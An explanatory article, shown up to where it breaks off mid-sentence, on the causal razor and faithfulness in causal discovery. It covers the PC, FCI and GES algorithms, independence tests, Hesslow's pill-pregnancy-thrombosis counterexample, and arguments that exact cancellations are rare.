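# No causation without association: the causal razor in causal discovery and its justification

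## The principle and the concepts it needs

Causal discovery is the attempt to learn which variables cause which from non-experimental data, such as surveys, medical records or economic series. The result is usually a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. Since the early 1990s, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have written many programs for causal discovery, and many of these programs follow a rule called the causal razor. They draw no arrow between two variables that are statistically independent, either outright or when the values of certain other measured variables are held fixed.

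*Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau 2025) gives an example of an inference that depends on the causal razor. Suppose that among British adults anxiety and body weight are not associated with each other, but each is associated with high blood pressure. A researcher concludes from the missing association that neither anxiety nor weight causes the other and that they have no common cause. The only structure that then fits the rest of the data is one in which anxiety and weight each raise blood pressure. Without the causal razor, the researcher could not draw the first conclusion, because weight might cause anxiety by routes whose effects happen to cancel out.

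The causal razor, in the singular, is only the rule about independent variables and missing edges. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) uses the plural for every assumption that narrows the set of candidate graphs, and more than a dozen such assumptions exist. "Simplicity assumptions" is a convenient label for them, although Lam remarks that some have no clear connection with simplicity.

### Two forms of the rule

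In its weak form, the rule is that if two variables are unconditionally independent, they are not causally linked. Papineau counts X and Y as causally linked if one causes the other, directly or through intermediaries, or if they have a common cause. A common effect alone does not make them causally linked.

The edge form also covers conditional independence, which holds when two variables carry no information about each other once the values of certain others are known. If two variables are independent given some set of the other measured variables (possibly the empty set), then no edge joins them. In *SAT-Based Causal Discovery under Weaker Assumptions*, Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues program this rule into a logic solver by turning each observed independence into a constraint that the two variables share no edge.

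*Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993), which set out much of this framework, illustrates the difference with an example. A child is exposed to chicken pox at daycare, catches the virus and later develops a rash. Exposure and rash are associated, so the weak form does not apply. But once the child is infected, the exposure makes no further difference to the rash, so the edge form removes the direct edge from exposure to rash and keeps the chain through infection. The edge form therefore applies to far more data than the weak form, but its conclusion is weaker, since two variables without an edge between them may still affect each other through a third.

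Independence in both forms means the absence of any association, linear or not, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give an example in which two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. They take three independent noise terms N1, N2 and N3, each with variance 1, and set X1 = N1, X2 = X1 + N2 and X3 = 2X1 − X2 + N3. Substitution gives X2 = N1 + N2 and X3 = N1 − N2 + N3, whose covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, although X2 directly causes X3. If the noise is not Gaussian (not bell-shaped), X2 and X3 are still dependent, so the causal razor does not apply to them, and a program that deleted the edge from X2 to X3 would be misusing a test for linear association. If the noise is Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, and applying the causal razor deletes a true edge.

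### The opposite inference from the familiar warning

Association does not prove causation, since two variables may be associated because the first causes the second, because the second causes the first, or because something else causes both. The causal razor lets us infer from the lack of an association that there is no causal edge. The warning that association does not prove causation neither supports nor undermines this inference, so a person who accepts the warning can consistently accept or reject the razor.

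*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarizes the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and Faithfulness as "no causation without correlation"; both conditions are defined exactly below. The first slogan is compatible with the warning that correlation does not imply causation because, as *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* (Forster, Raskutti and colleagues) points out, it requires some causal connection behind an association but leaves open which one, and there may be several at once.

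The first slogan has disputed exceptions too. Bread prices in London and sea levels in Venice have both risen since 1800, so they are associated, and certain measurements on pairs of quantum particles show associations that no ordinary common cause explains. Papineau regards the exceptions to the second slogan as more damaging to any attempt to define causation by association, because ordinary causes produce them and they involve no unusual kind of association.

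### Causal graphs and the Markov condition

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. An edge from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the measured variables. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, define this by an imagined experiment. X is a direct cause of Y if an experimenter could hold all the other measured variables at some fixed values and change the probabilities of Y by changing X alone. Adding a variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. For example, striking a match is a direct cause of the flame until the temperature of the sulphur is included as a variable.

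Most of the theory also assumes causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of two measured variables is also measured. If social class raises both anxiety and blood pressure but is not measured, the two will be associated even with no edge between them. This assumption is strong, but it mainly guards against false edges, whereas the dispute over the causal razor concerns missing edges and arises even when sufficiency holds.

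To find out which independences a graph entails, one looks at the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows at first. A variable on a path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor anything downstream of it belongs to the set. When a set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. On three variables the test gives these results for the graphs with two or three edges:

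| Graph | Independence it entails |
|---|---|
| X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z or X ← Y → Z | X and Z given Y |
| X → Y ← Z | X and Z outright |
| Any graph that joins all three pairs | None |

The collider in the second row behaves in the opposite way from the middle variable in the first, because holding it fixed creates an association between its causes. Anxiety and weight may be independent in the population, but among people with the same high blood pressure, a low weight makes anxiety the more likely explanation.

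The Markov condition connects the graph with the data by requiring every variable to be independent of its non-descendants (the variables that no chain of arrows from it reaches), given its direct causes. Equivalently, every independence that the true causal graph entails by d-separation holds in the probability distribution. Kugler and colleagues argue that the condition adds almost no further assumption, because anyone who describes a system by equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term has already committed to it.

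The Markov condition cannot rule out an edge, because it specifies which independences must hold but not which dependences must. A graph that joins every pair of variables entails no independences, so it satisfies the condition whatever the probabilities are. Three variables have six such complete graphs, one for each ordering, and ten variables have 3,628,800. No dataset of any size can eliminate any of them. Zhang and Spirtes accordingly hold that nothing follows from the independence of X and Y if only the Markov condition is assumed. Forster and colleagues say the condition can show that some arrows must be present but never which ones to leave out. Without a further principle, a causal discovery program would always have to report that any variable might be a cause of any other.

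### Faithfulness and Markov equivalence

The usual further principle is Faithfulness, which requires the true causal graph to entail every independence in the probabilities. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) presents it in the standard way, as the converse of the Markov condition. If the graph has only two variables and an arrow from X to Y, every joint distribution satisfies the Markov condition, but only those in which X and Y are associated satisfy Faithfulness.

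The edge form of the causal razor needs only the part of Faithfulness called adjacency-faithfulness, the condition that directly connected variables are dependent given every set of the other variables. The edge form is the contrapositive of this condition. Full Faithfulness also covers pairs with no edge between them. In the chain X → Y → Z, it requires X and Z to be associated unconditionally, and in the collider X → Y ← Z, it requires them to be associated given Y. These extra requirements help a program decide which way arrows point. An objection to Faithfulness that applies only to them does not affect the edge form.

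Even with both conditions, independences rarely identify a single graph. The three graphs in the first row of the table entail the same independence and no other, so data on independence cannot distinguish them. They form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all causal graphs that entail the same independences. The 25 causal graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes. The collider X → Y ← Z is the only graph in its class, so colliders are valuable to a discovery program, which can infer the direction of both arrows when the independences fit a collider.

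An equivalence class with several members can still be informative. Zhang and Spirtes describe a five-variable system in which contraceptive pills affect both pregnancy and a clotting chemical in the blood, each of these affects thrombosis (blood clots), and thrombosis causes chest pain. Three graphs are equivalent in this example, but all three have the same adjacencies and imply the same effect on chest pain from bringing about thrombosis.

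### Pills, pregnancy and thrombosis

The standard counterexample to the causal razor, which Hesslow described in 1976, uses nearly the same variables. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The pills therefore raise the risk by one route and lower it by another.

A linear version makes the arithmetic visible. Let B stand for pills, P for pregnancy and T for thrombosis, treated for simplicity as continuous quantities with Gaussian noise and variance 1:

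P = −0.5 B + noise

T = 0.2 B + 0.4 P + noise

The noise terms are independent of B and of each other. The covariance of pills and thrombosis is the direct effect plus the product of the coefficients along the indirect route, 0.2 + (−0.5)(0.4) = 0. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, B and T are then fully independent. The other correlations follow from the same equations:

| Pair | Correlation outright | Correlation given the third variable |
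|---|---|---|
| B and P | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| P and T | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B and T | 0 | 0.18 |

The true graph joins all three pairs and so entails no independence, yet the distribution contains one. The Markov condition holds, as it does for any complete graph, but Faithfulness and adjacency-faithfulness both fail. The independence arises from cancellation, in which a cause acts along two or more routes whose effects sum to zero. The pattern in the table is the one that B → P ← T entails, and no other graph belongs to its equivalence class. A program that applies the causal razor will therefore report that thrombosis causes pregnancy and that pills have no causal connection to thrombosis.

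Whether the example also refutes the weak form depends on what one means by a cause. Papineau holds that the pills and thrombosis are linked "twice over", directly and through pregnancy, and that the weak form is false of them. Zhang and Spirtes distinguish a direct cause, relative to a set of variables, from a total cause, which makes a difference when an experimenter changes it alone. With these coefficients, giving everyone more of the pill would leave the distribution of thrombosis unchanged, so B is not a total cause of T. A defender of the weak form could therefore restrict it to total causes. The edge form would still fail, because an experimenter who held pregnancy fixed would find that each extra unit of B raises T by 0.2. A doctor would also want this number for a woman who cannot become pregnant for some other reason.

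The causal razor can also fail when there is only one route from cause to effect. Forster and colleagues discuss a bell that rings whenever two fair coins land the same way up. Each coin is a direct cause of the ringing, but the bell rings half the time whether the first coin shows heads or tails, so that coin and the ringing are independent. Here too the independence depends on an exact value, the second coin's 0.5 probability of landing heads. If that probability is 0.6, the bell rings in 60 per cent of the cases where the first coin shows heads and in 40 per cent of those where it shows tails.

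### A claim about the world or a rule of choice

The causal razor can be read as a claim about the world or as a rule for choosing between hypotheses. The claim is that if two variables are independent, either unconditionally or conditional on other variables, there is no edge between them in the true causal graph. The rule is to prefer, when two graphs both fit the data, the one that entails the independence over the one that merely allows it.

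The claim can vary in strength. A researcher who wants results from a medical survey needs it to hold nearly always, and can treat an exact cancellation as what Papineau calls "an unlucky freak". A philosopher who defines causation as a pattern of associations needs it to hold without exception, because that definition makes a cause without an association impossible. Papineau once defended a theory of this kind but now rejects it, partly because Hesslow's case seems possible, however rare it may be.

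The rule is compatible with exceptions. *Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats Faithfulness as a methodological principle. If X and Z are independent, X might still affect Z by two routes that cancel, but a graph that implies the independence is preferable. Zhang (2012), in *A comparison of three Occam's razors for Markovian causal models*, likewise treats Faithfulness and two weaker conditions as constraints in the style of Occam's razor, the maxim that favours the simpler of two hypotheses. Zhalama and colleagues report that the Markov condition is commonly grounded in the nature of causation, while Faithfulness is defended as a matter of method.

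Writers do not always separate the claim about the world from the rule for choosing hypotheses. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) first describes faithfulness as excluding cancellations because they are unlikely coincidences among the parameters, which is a claim about how the world tends to be. It then says that faithfulness resembles Occam's razor in favouring simpler explanations, which is a ground for preferring one hypothesis to another. The claim and the rule need different defences. Evidence that cancellations are common would count directly against the claim, but it would count against the rule only if some other rule did better, and that comparison is not straightforward.

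Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, points out that two causal systems can have different graphs but identical probabilities, in which case no amount of non-experimental data can tell them apart. For example, the correlations in the table above, from Hesslow's case, could also come from a population whose true graph is B → P ← T. A method that tends towards the right graph in one population tends towards the wrong graph in the other. Lin asks which of these two errors a good method should risk, a question that does not require assuming that cancellations never happen. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) similarly distinguishes assuming a simplicity condition from "proceeding as if" it held.

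## How constraint-based algorithms use the principle

Constraint-based algorithms test which variables in a dataset are independent and then look for the causal graphs that entail those independences. The best known is the PC algorithm, named for the first initials of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. PC applies the causal razor every time it removes an edge.

### The PC algorithm step by step

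PC starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables. It then tests the pairs in rounds, first for independence without holding any other variable fixed, then for independence given one other variable, then given two, and so on. When it first finds that a pair is independent, it deletes the edge and stores the set of variables it held fixed, known as the separating set. It draws the sets it tests only from the current neighbours of the two variables, so it has fewer sets to test as edges are deleted. The rounds end when no variable has enough neighbours left to supply a larger set.

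Next, PC looks for unshielded triples, which are three variables X, Y and Z with edges X – Y and Y – Z but no edge between X and Z. If Y is not in the separating set of X and Z, PC orients the edges as X → Y ← Z, making Y a collider, because if Y were the middle of a chain or a common cause, X and Z should be independent only with Y held fixed.

The rules for the last step come from Meek's *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge* (2013; first published 1995). They use no data, and each directs an edge when the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider in an unshielded triple. For example, if the graph contains X → Y and Y – Z but no edge between X and Z, the rule gives Y → Z, because Z → Y would make Y a collider that the previous step did not find. Meek proved that three such rules are enough to direct every edge that points the same way in all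 graphs of a Markov equivalence class. A fourth rule is needed only when the researcher adds background knowledge, such as the order of events in time.

The five-variable thrombosis system makes a convenient test case. In it, pills affect pregnancy and a clotting chemical, both of these affect thrombosis, and thrombosis causes chest pain. Suppose that no routes cancel and that PC's tests never err. PC begins with ten edges and deletes five of them:

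| Variables held fixed | Edges deleted | Separating set |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | – |
| One | Pregnancy – chemical | Pills |
| One | Chest pain – pills, chest pain – pregnancy, chest pain – chemical | Thrombosis |
| Two | Pills – thrombosis | Pregnancy and chemical |

The five remaining edges are the true ones. Thrombosis is not in the separating set of pregnancy and the chemical, so PC directs the edges from both into thrombosis. It then uses Meek's rule to direct the edge thrombosis → chest pain. The two edges at pills stay undirected because three graphs fit the independences equally well.

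Deleting an edge at the first independence saves a lot of computation. The SGS algorithm, a predecessor of PC, checked each pair of variables against every possible conditioning set, which comes to about 50 million combinations for 20 variables. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, report that PC can handle hundreds or thousands of variables when each has few neighbours. The causal razor allows PC to skip the remaining tests for a pair, because it makes one independence enough to remove the edge. Zhang and Spirtes (2016), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, list speed among the benefits of Faithfulness, along with correct answers from smaller samples.

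### What each step assumes

PC needs the Markov condition to remove false edges. If two variables have no edge between them in the true graph, the direct causes of one of them d-separate the pair. The Markov condition then implies that the two variables are independent conditional on those causes, which PC can detect. The condition does not ensure that PC keeps true edges. For that, PC relies on two parts of Faithfulness that *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012; first presented in 2006) distinguishes.

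Adjacency-faithfulness is the assumption that directly connected variables stay dependent whichever other variables are held fixed. It justifies the edge deletions. It also justifies the shortcut of searching only among current neighbours for variables to hold fixed, because a variable's direct causes remain among its neighbours as long as no true edge is deleted.

Orientation-faithfulness is a condition on the unshielded triples X – Y – Z of the true graph. If Y is a collider, X and Z must be dependent given every set that contains Y. If Y is not a collider, X and Z must be dependent given every set that leaves Y out. This justifies the step in which PC finds colliders, because it guarantees that any set PC finds that separates X and Z will contain Y exactly when Y is not a collider.

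The second condition can fail while the first holds. Ramsey and colleagues mention chains in which causation is not transitive, which a lamp can illustrate. The lamp is off half the time, for reasons unrelated to a switch, and otherwise glows red or green depending on the switch. A light meter detects whether the lamp is on but not its colour. The switch affects the lamp and the lamp affects the meter, yet the switch and the meter are independent, both unconditionally and given the state of the lamp. PC rightly deletes the edge between switch and meter. But because it does so in the first round, it stores an empty separating set, treats the lamp as a collider, and wrongly directs an edge from the meter to the lamp. Every deletion was correct, so the causal razor has not failed here.

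Lam notes that the two conditions together are called restricted faithfulness. They are weaker than full Faithfulness. According to *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023), the violations in the literature typically break one condition or the other, but a distribution can satisfy both and still contain an independence that the true graph does not entail.

### PC on the pill example

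Suppose PC is given the exact correlations in the linear version of Hesslow's case, where the direct effect of the pill (B) on thrombosis (T) cancels its effect through pregnancy (P).

In the first round, PC finds that only B and T are uncorrelated, so it deletes the edge B – T and stores an empty separating set for that pair. In the second round, it tests B and P given T, and P and T given B. Neither partial correlation (the correlation with the third variable held fixed) is zero, so both edges stay. B – P – T is now an unshielded triple, and P is not in the separating set for B and T. PC therefore outputs B → P ← T, a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy.

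A researcher who fits a linear model to this graph gets P = −0.5 B + 0.3 T + noise. The fit to the data is perfect, but several of its predictions about interventions are wrong:

| Intervention | True effect | Effect according to PC's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Raise B by 1, observe P | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raise B by 1, observe T | 0 | 0 |
| Raise B by 1 with P held fixed, observe T | 0.2 | 0 |
| Raise P by 1, observe T | 0.4 | 0 |
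| Raise T by 1, observe P | 0 | 0.3 |

Applying the causal razor, PC deleted only the edge from B to T, which has a coefficient of 0.2. Its larger error was to reverse the edge between P and T. PC oriented that edge using the separating set of B and T, which a cancellation had produced.

PC never tests B and T given P, because it has already removed the edge between them. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (Faller and Janzing, 2025) proposes using such leftover tests to look for errors in a finished graph. In this example the leftover test reveals no error, since a collider at P entails an association between B and T given P, and the partial correlation is 0.18.

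Meek's procedure lets a researcher use background knowledge to forbid certain arrows in advance. If the researcher forbids the arrow from thrombosis to pregnancy, the procedure stops and reports failure, because no other graph entails exactly the independence in the data. The researcher then knows that an assumption is false, but not which edge is missing.

A wrong deletion can also leave a false edge in place. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-variable example, which is easy to adapt to the pills. Suppose that pills and pregnancy also affect migraine, that the pill's two routes to migraine cancel too, and that thrombosis and migraine do not affect each other. Thrombosis and migraine are then independent given pills and pregnancy together. But PC deleted the edges between pills and both illnesses in the first round, so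 pills are no longer a neighbour of either illness, and PC never tests whether thrombosis and migraine are independent given both pills and pregnancy. It therefore reports a false edge between thrombosis and migraine.

### Independence as a test that did not reject

With real data, PC has to judge independence from a sample. For continuous data most programs use Fisher's z test by default. Let r be the sample partial correlation between X and Y with k other variables held fixed, and let n be the number of cases. The test first transforms r into

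z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If the data are Gaussian and X and Y are independent given the k variables, then √(n − k − 3) · z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In the version that Kalisch and Bühlmann describe, PC deletes the edge when

√(n − k − 3) · |z| ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2)

Here α is the significance level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The right-hand side is 1.96 for α = 0.05 and 1.64 for α = 0.10.

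Suppose the sample correlation between pregnancy and thrombosis equals the true value of 0.3. With 100 cases, the left-hand side is 3.05 and PC keeps the edge in the first round. With 40 cases it is 1.88, so PC deletes the edge at α = 0.05 but keeps it at α = 0.10. The causal razor covers variables that are independent, but PC applies it to variables for which the test did not reject independence. Which edges PC deletes therefore depends on the significance level and on the test's power, its chance of detecting an association that exists.

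Lowering the significance level α makes PC more likely to remove an edge and so treat a cause as absent, whereas in a clinical trial it makes researchers less likely to conclude that a drug works. PC keeps an edge only if every test on it rejects independence, so each additional conditioning set is another chance to lose a true edge.

Kalisch and Bühlmann treat α as the only tuning parameter of PC. They prove that the chance of finding exactly the right edges tends to 1 as the sample grows, provided that the distribution is Gaussian and faithful, the graph is sparse, the nonzero partial correlations do not shrink too fast, and α falls towards zero at a suitable rate. Their formula for a suitable α contains a lower bound on the nonzero partial correlations, which researchers do not know, so they cannot use it to choose α for a particular dataset.

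*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes how test errors spread. If a test rejects a true independence, a false edge stays in the graph. If it misses an association, the algorithm removes a true edge, and the separating set it stores may cause errors in later steps. Faller and Janzing give an example in which a single wrong test result can change the graph by an arbitrarily large amount. In simulations with 1,000 cases, Ramsey and colleagues found that PC added many false arrowheads, apparently because it too often classified unshielded triples as colliders. A weak edge could produce this error in a chain X → Y → Z. The test finds X and Z unconditionally independent, so PC stores an empty separating set and marks Y as a collider, as it did with the lamp.

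Fisher's z test also misses associations that are not linear, a defect that more data cannot cure. The survey sorts the alternatives into families, which make different demands on the data:

| Family of tests | What it checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation (Fisher's z) | Linear association with other variables held fixed | Needs roughly Gaussian data |
| Contingency tables (χ² and G²) | Whether counts in categories fit independence | Cells empty out quickly as more variables are held fixed |
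| Regression | Whether X improves a prediction of Y from the other variables | Needs the right form of model |
| Nearest neighbours | How much information X and Y share, estimated from similar cases | Needs large samples and runs slowly |
| Kernels | Non-linear association of many shapes | Computing time of the exact version grows with the cube of the sample size |
| Machine learning | Association left over after flexible models have predicted X and Y from the rest | Little testing so far inside discovery programs |

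For most of these tests, power falls sharply as the number of variables held fixed grows. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that a conditional independence test that limits false rejections for all continuous distributions has no power against any alternative. Every usable test therefore assumes something about the shape of the data, and an edge deletion is only as reliable as that assumption. According to the survey, few of the biomedical studies it cites report which test they used.

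It also argues that correct test decisions are PC's most fragile assumption in practice, because Faithfulness is a property of the system under study, whereas the accuracy of the tests depends on the analyst's choices. But the accuracy of the tests also depends on the system. When associations along different paths nearly cancel, Faithfulness still holds, but a test is likely to miss the weak association that remains.

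### Control of false positive edges

PC runs hundreds or thousands of tests in a single search, usually without any correction for their number. Jahn and colleagues offer a version of PC with a guarantee about its errors, and the guarantee covers false positives. They count an output graph as free of false positives if it entails no dependence that the true graph does not entail. Their false discovery rate is, roughly, the share of reported edges that one would have to remove to reach such a graph. For linear Gaussian systems, and under a condition much weaker than Faithfulness, they prove that the expected rate is at most

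(Δ + 1) · α + p

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph, and p is the chance that a preliminary step misses an edge it should have found. With Δ = 3, α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the bound is 0.21.

The algorithm gets this guarantee partly by drawing its conditioning sets from a wider neighbourhood than PC does. In the migraine case, it tests whether thrombosis and migraine are independent given pills and pregnancy, finds that they are, and removes the false edge between them. It still deletes the two true edges from pills to the illnesses, because it finds those pairs independent too, and it marks the directions of the remaining edges as ambiguous.

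So the guarantee does not limit the error that the causal razor can cause. In the original pill example, the true graph joins all three pairs and entails no independence, so no output can contain a false positive. PC's graph B → P ← T therefore has a false discovery rate of zero, although it lacks one edge and reverses another. The reversed arrow does not count as a false positive because the true graph's equivalence class includes graphs with that arrow in either direction. A program that always reported no edges would also have a rate of zero.

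Jahn and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a false causal claim can do more harm than a missed one. This is plausible for a geneticist choosing which of a thousand candidate genes to study in the laboratory, but much less so for someone checking a drug for side effects, because people may read a missing edge as evidence that the drug is safe.

### Unmeasured common causes and score-based search

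PC assumes causal sufficiency, but the FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) does not. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) showed that, if its output is reinterpreted, FCI also works when the way cases entered the sample may have distorted the associations. FCI begins with the same deletions as PC. It then runs further tests with larger conditioning sets, because when there are unmeasured common causes, conditioning on the neighbours of two variables may not be enough to separate them. Its output has three kinds of mark at the ends of edges. An arrowhead at X means that X is not a cause of the variable at the other end, a tail at X means that X is a cause of that variable, and a circle means that FCI has not determined which is true.

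Deleting an edge in FCI supports a stronger conclusion than deleting one in PC, because it also rules out an unmeasured common cause of the two variables. In the pill example, FCI deletes the edge between B and T, as PC does, and marks the two remaining edges with arrowheads at P and circles at the other ends. This output does not imply that thrombosis causes pregnancy, since an unmeasured common cause could explain their association. But the arrowhead at P on the edge with T still wrongly implies that pregnancy does not cause thrombosis.

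Score-based algorithms test no independences one by one. They give each graph a score for how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and search for the best total. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in one form is

BIC = log-likelihood − (d / 2) · ln n

where d is the number of free parameters and n the number of cases. The best-known search of this kind is GES (Greedy Equivalence Search). Khamseh (2025), in the lecture course *Methods for Causal Inference*, contrasts the starting point of GES with that of PC and FCI. GES begins with an empty graph, adds edges and afterwards removes some, whereas the other two begin with all possible edges.

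In the pill example, the complete graph and B → P ← T both fit the true distribution exactly, but the complete graph has one more coefficient. With 1,000 cases, the penalty for that coefficient is ½ ln 1,000, or about 3.45. The extra edge improves the fit by more than this only if the sample correlation between B and T exceeds about 0.083 in size, when the true value is zero. Fisher's z test at α = 0.05 would keep the edge, at least in the first round, at any correlation beyond about 0.062. GES therefore ends with the same false graph as PC in nearly every sample of this size, and its penalty makes it somewhat more likely than PC to leave the edge out. The penalty grows with the sample, but any improvement in fit from the extra edge is still due to chance.

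The two approaches can still disagree about directions. Ramsey and colleagues consider three discrete variables in which X and Z are independent both unconditionally and given Y, as the switch and the meter were. PC makes Y a collider because it finds the unconditional independence first. GES chooses a graph without a collider because it needs fewer parameters. In the lamp example, the chain has eight free probabilities and the collider ten, so GES would correctly choose the chain and PC would be wrong. GES would be wrong if the true graph were a collider that happened to produce the same distribution.

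PC and GES also differ in how readily they add edges in finite samples. In Kalisch and Bühlmann's simulations, 91 per cent of the edges PC found were correct, a far higher share than for GES. GES found a larger proportion of the true edges but also added more false ones.

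## The case that the principle is almost always true

PC and similar algorithms can delete true edges when the causal razor fails, so researchers who rely on them need reason to think it rarely fails. If causation consisted in association, the razor could never fail. Most defenders now make the weaker claim that exceptions are possible but improbable enough to ignore.

### Causation as a pattern of association

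I. J. Good in the early 1960s and Patrick Suppes in 1970 proposed the first probabilistic theories of causation. In Papineau's summary of their common idea, an earlier quantity X causes a later quantity Y if and only if the two are positively associated and holding some set of still earlier quantities fixed does not remove the association. A falling barometer precedes storms but does not count as a cause of them, because holding the earlier air pressure fixed removes the association.

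Wolfgang Spohn, Clark Glymour and the younger Papineau later defended versions that make no use of time, since patterns of association can themselves show the direction of causation, as they do with colliders. Papineau sets out one such definition, inspired by the work of Daniel Hausman. A causes B if and only if

1. A is associated with B,
2. everything associated with A is associated with B, and
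3. something associated with B is not associated with A.

In the example of anxiety, weight and blood pressure, anxiety counts as a cause of blood pressure. Weight satisfies the third clause because it is associated with blood pressure but not with anxiety. Blood pressure does not count as a cause of anxiety, because weight violates the second clause when the test is applied in that direction.

On a theory of this kind, the causal razor is true by definition, at least in its weak form. The theory would also explain why people can infer causes from associations. Those who think that causes merely happen to produce recognizable associations have to treat this ability as good fortune, or as "a gift from the gods", a phrase of Judea Pearl's that Papineau quotes.

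The pill example refutes the definition. Applied to pills, pregnancy and thrombosis alone, it gives the same wrong answers as PC, including that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Defenders of probabilistic theories reply to errors from omitted variables that the true causal pattern is the one that survives as more variables are added. Suppose we add an inherited clotting disorder that raises the risk of thrombosis and has no link with pills or pregnancy. The disorder is associated with thrombosis but not with pregnancy, so thrombosis no longer counts as a cause of pregnancy. But the definition still doesn't count pills or pregnancy as causes of thrombosis, though both are. Pills fail the first clause, and pregnancy fails the second because pills are associated with pregnancy but not with thrombosis.

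The possibility of exact cancellation refutes the theory that causes are nothing but associations, even if it never occurs in a real population. In the same way, it is wrong to define a square as a figure with four equal sides, since a rhombus is possible even if nobody has ever drawn one.

It would not help either to reply that the pills are not a total cause of thrombosis, because pregnancy is a total cause in this example and the definition denies that too. Papineau adds that general associations do not establish what caused the effect in an individual case. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a smoker with lung cancer may have got it from asbestos, so there must be more to causation than the associations show.

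### Causes as ancestors in a system of laws

Papineau's current theory bases causation on the laws that produce the associations. He considers systems of laws that order quantities and give each one as a function of those before it and a noise term. The noise terms stand for all the finer detail that determines the exact outcome, and they must be independent of each other. X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in such a system, meaning that Y depends on X directly or through other quantities.

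For weight (W), anxiety (A) and blood pressure (H), the laws might be

W = e₁

A = e₂

H = aW + bA + e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the noise terms. Algebra alone does not give these equations a direction, since one can rewrite the third with weight on the left, as W = H/a − (b/a)A − e₃/a. But if H now comes first in the order, its noise term is ae₁ + be₂ + e₃, and the noise term for W is −(b/a)e₂ − e₃/a. The two have e₂ and e₃ in common, so they are no longer independent, and for Papineau the rewritten equations do not describe causes.

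The inference from association to causal connection can be proved from this theory. If two quantities depend on entirely separate noise terms, they must be independent, so if they are associated, one must be an ancestor of the other or they must share an ancestor. The causal razor cannot be proved this way. When X is an ancestor of Y, both depend on the noise term of X, so they normally vary together, but the coefficients can prevent this. In the pill example, substituting the equation for pregnancy into the one for thrombosis removes B, although B is still an ancestor of T because the law for T contains it. Papineau concludes that researchers can generally rely on Faithfulness but that exceptions are possible, each of which would be "a surprising fluke".

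The theory has trouble with the same example when the noise is Gaussian. The equations that fit PC's false graph B → P ← T give the same probabilities as the true ones, and their noise terms are also independent. Read literally, the theory implies that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Papineau accepts that people can contrive such systems and proposes to exclude those that are not genuinely lawlike or do not fit into a larger system with more quantities. The clotting disorder shows that this proposal may be hard to apply. The false system can include the disorder if it also has an arrow from the disorder to pregnancy that exactly cancels the route through thrombosis. Although this cancellation looks contrived, the true system also contains an exact cancellation.

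Papineau's theory therefore allows for flukes without showing that they are rare. The usual argument that they are rare is mathematical and dates from the 1990s.

### Why exact cancellation has no volume

Let a be the effect of pills on pregnancy, b the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis and c the direct effect of pills on thrombosis. Pills and thrombosis are independent exactly when

c + ab = 0

If a is −0.5 and b is 0.4, this happens when c is 0.2 but not when it is 0.199 or 0.201. Each choice of the three coefficients is a point in three-dimensional space, and the points that satisfy the equation form a curved surface. A surface has no volume, so if the coefficients were drawn at random from a smooth distribution over the space, the probability of landing exactly on it would be zero.

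With each variable scaled to variance 1, the true graph in the pill example could violate Faithfulness in three ways:

| Independence | Condition on the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Pills and thrombosis | c + ab = 0 |
| Pregnancy and thrombosis | b + ac = 0 |
| Pills and pregnancy, given thrombosis | a = (b + ac)(c + ab) |

The three other possible independences would require a, b or c to be zero, so one of the arrows would not exist. The second row shows that a common cause can also hide an effect. If a is −0.5, c is 0.2 and b is only 0.1, pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis but goes with lower use of the pill, and this cancels out the pill's own effect. Each condition describes a surface, and the three surfaces together have no volume.

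Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* that, for any causal graph with linear effects and Gaussian noise, the parameter values that violate Faithfulness have zero Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995, Meek (2013) proved the same for variables with a finite number of values.

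The bell that rings when two coins match is the simplest example of the second theorem. If q is the probability that the second coin lands heads, the ringing is independent of the first coin only if 2q − 1 = 0. The only solution is q = 0.5, a single point with zero length in the range of possible values of q.

Meek's proof extends this reasoning to every graph. X and Y are independent given Z if, for all values x, y and z,

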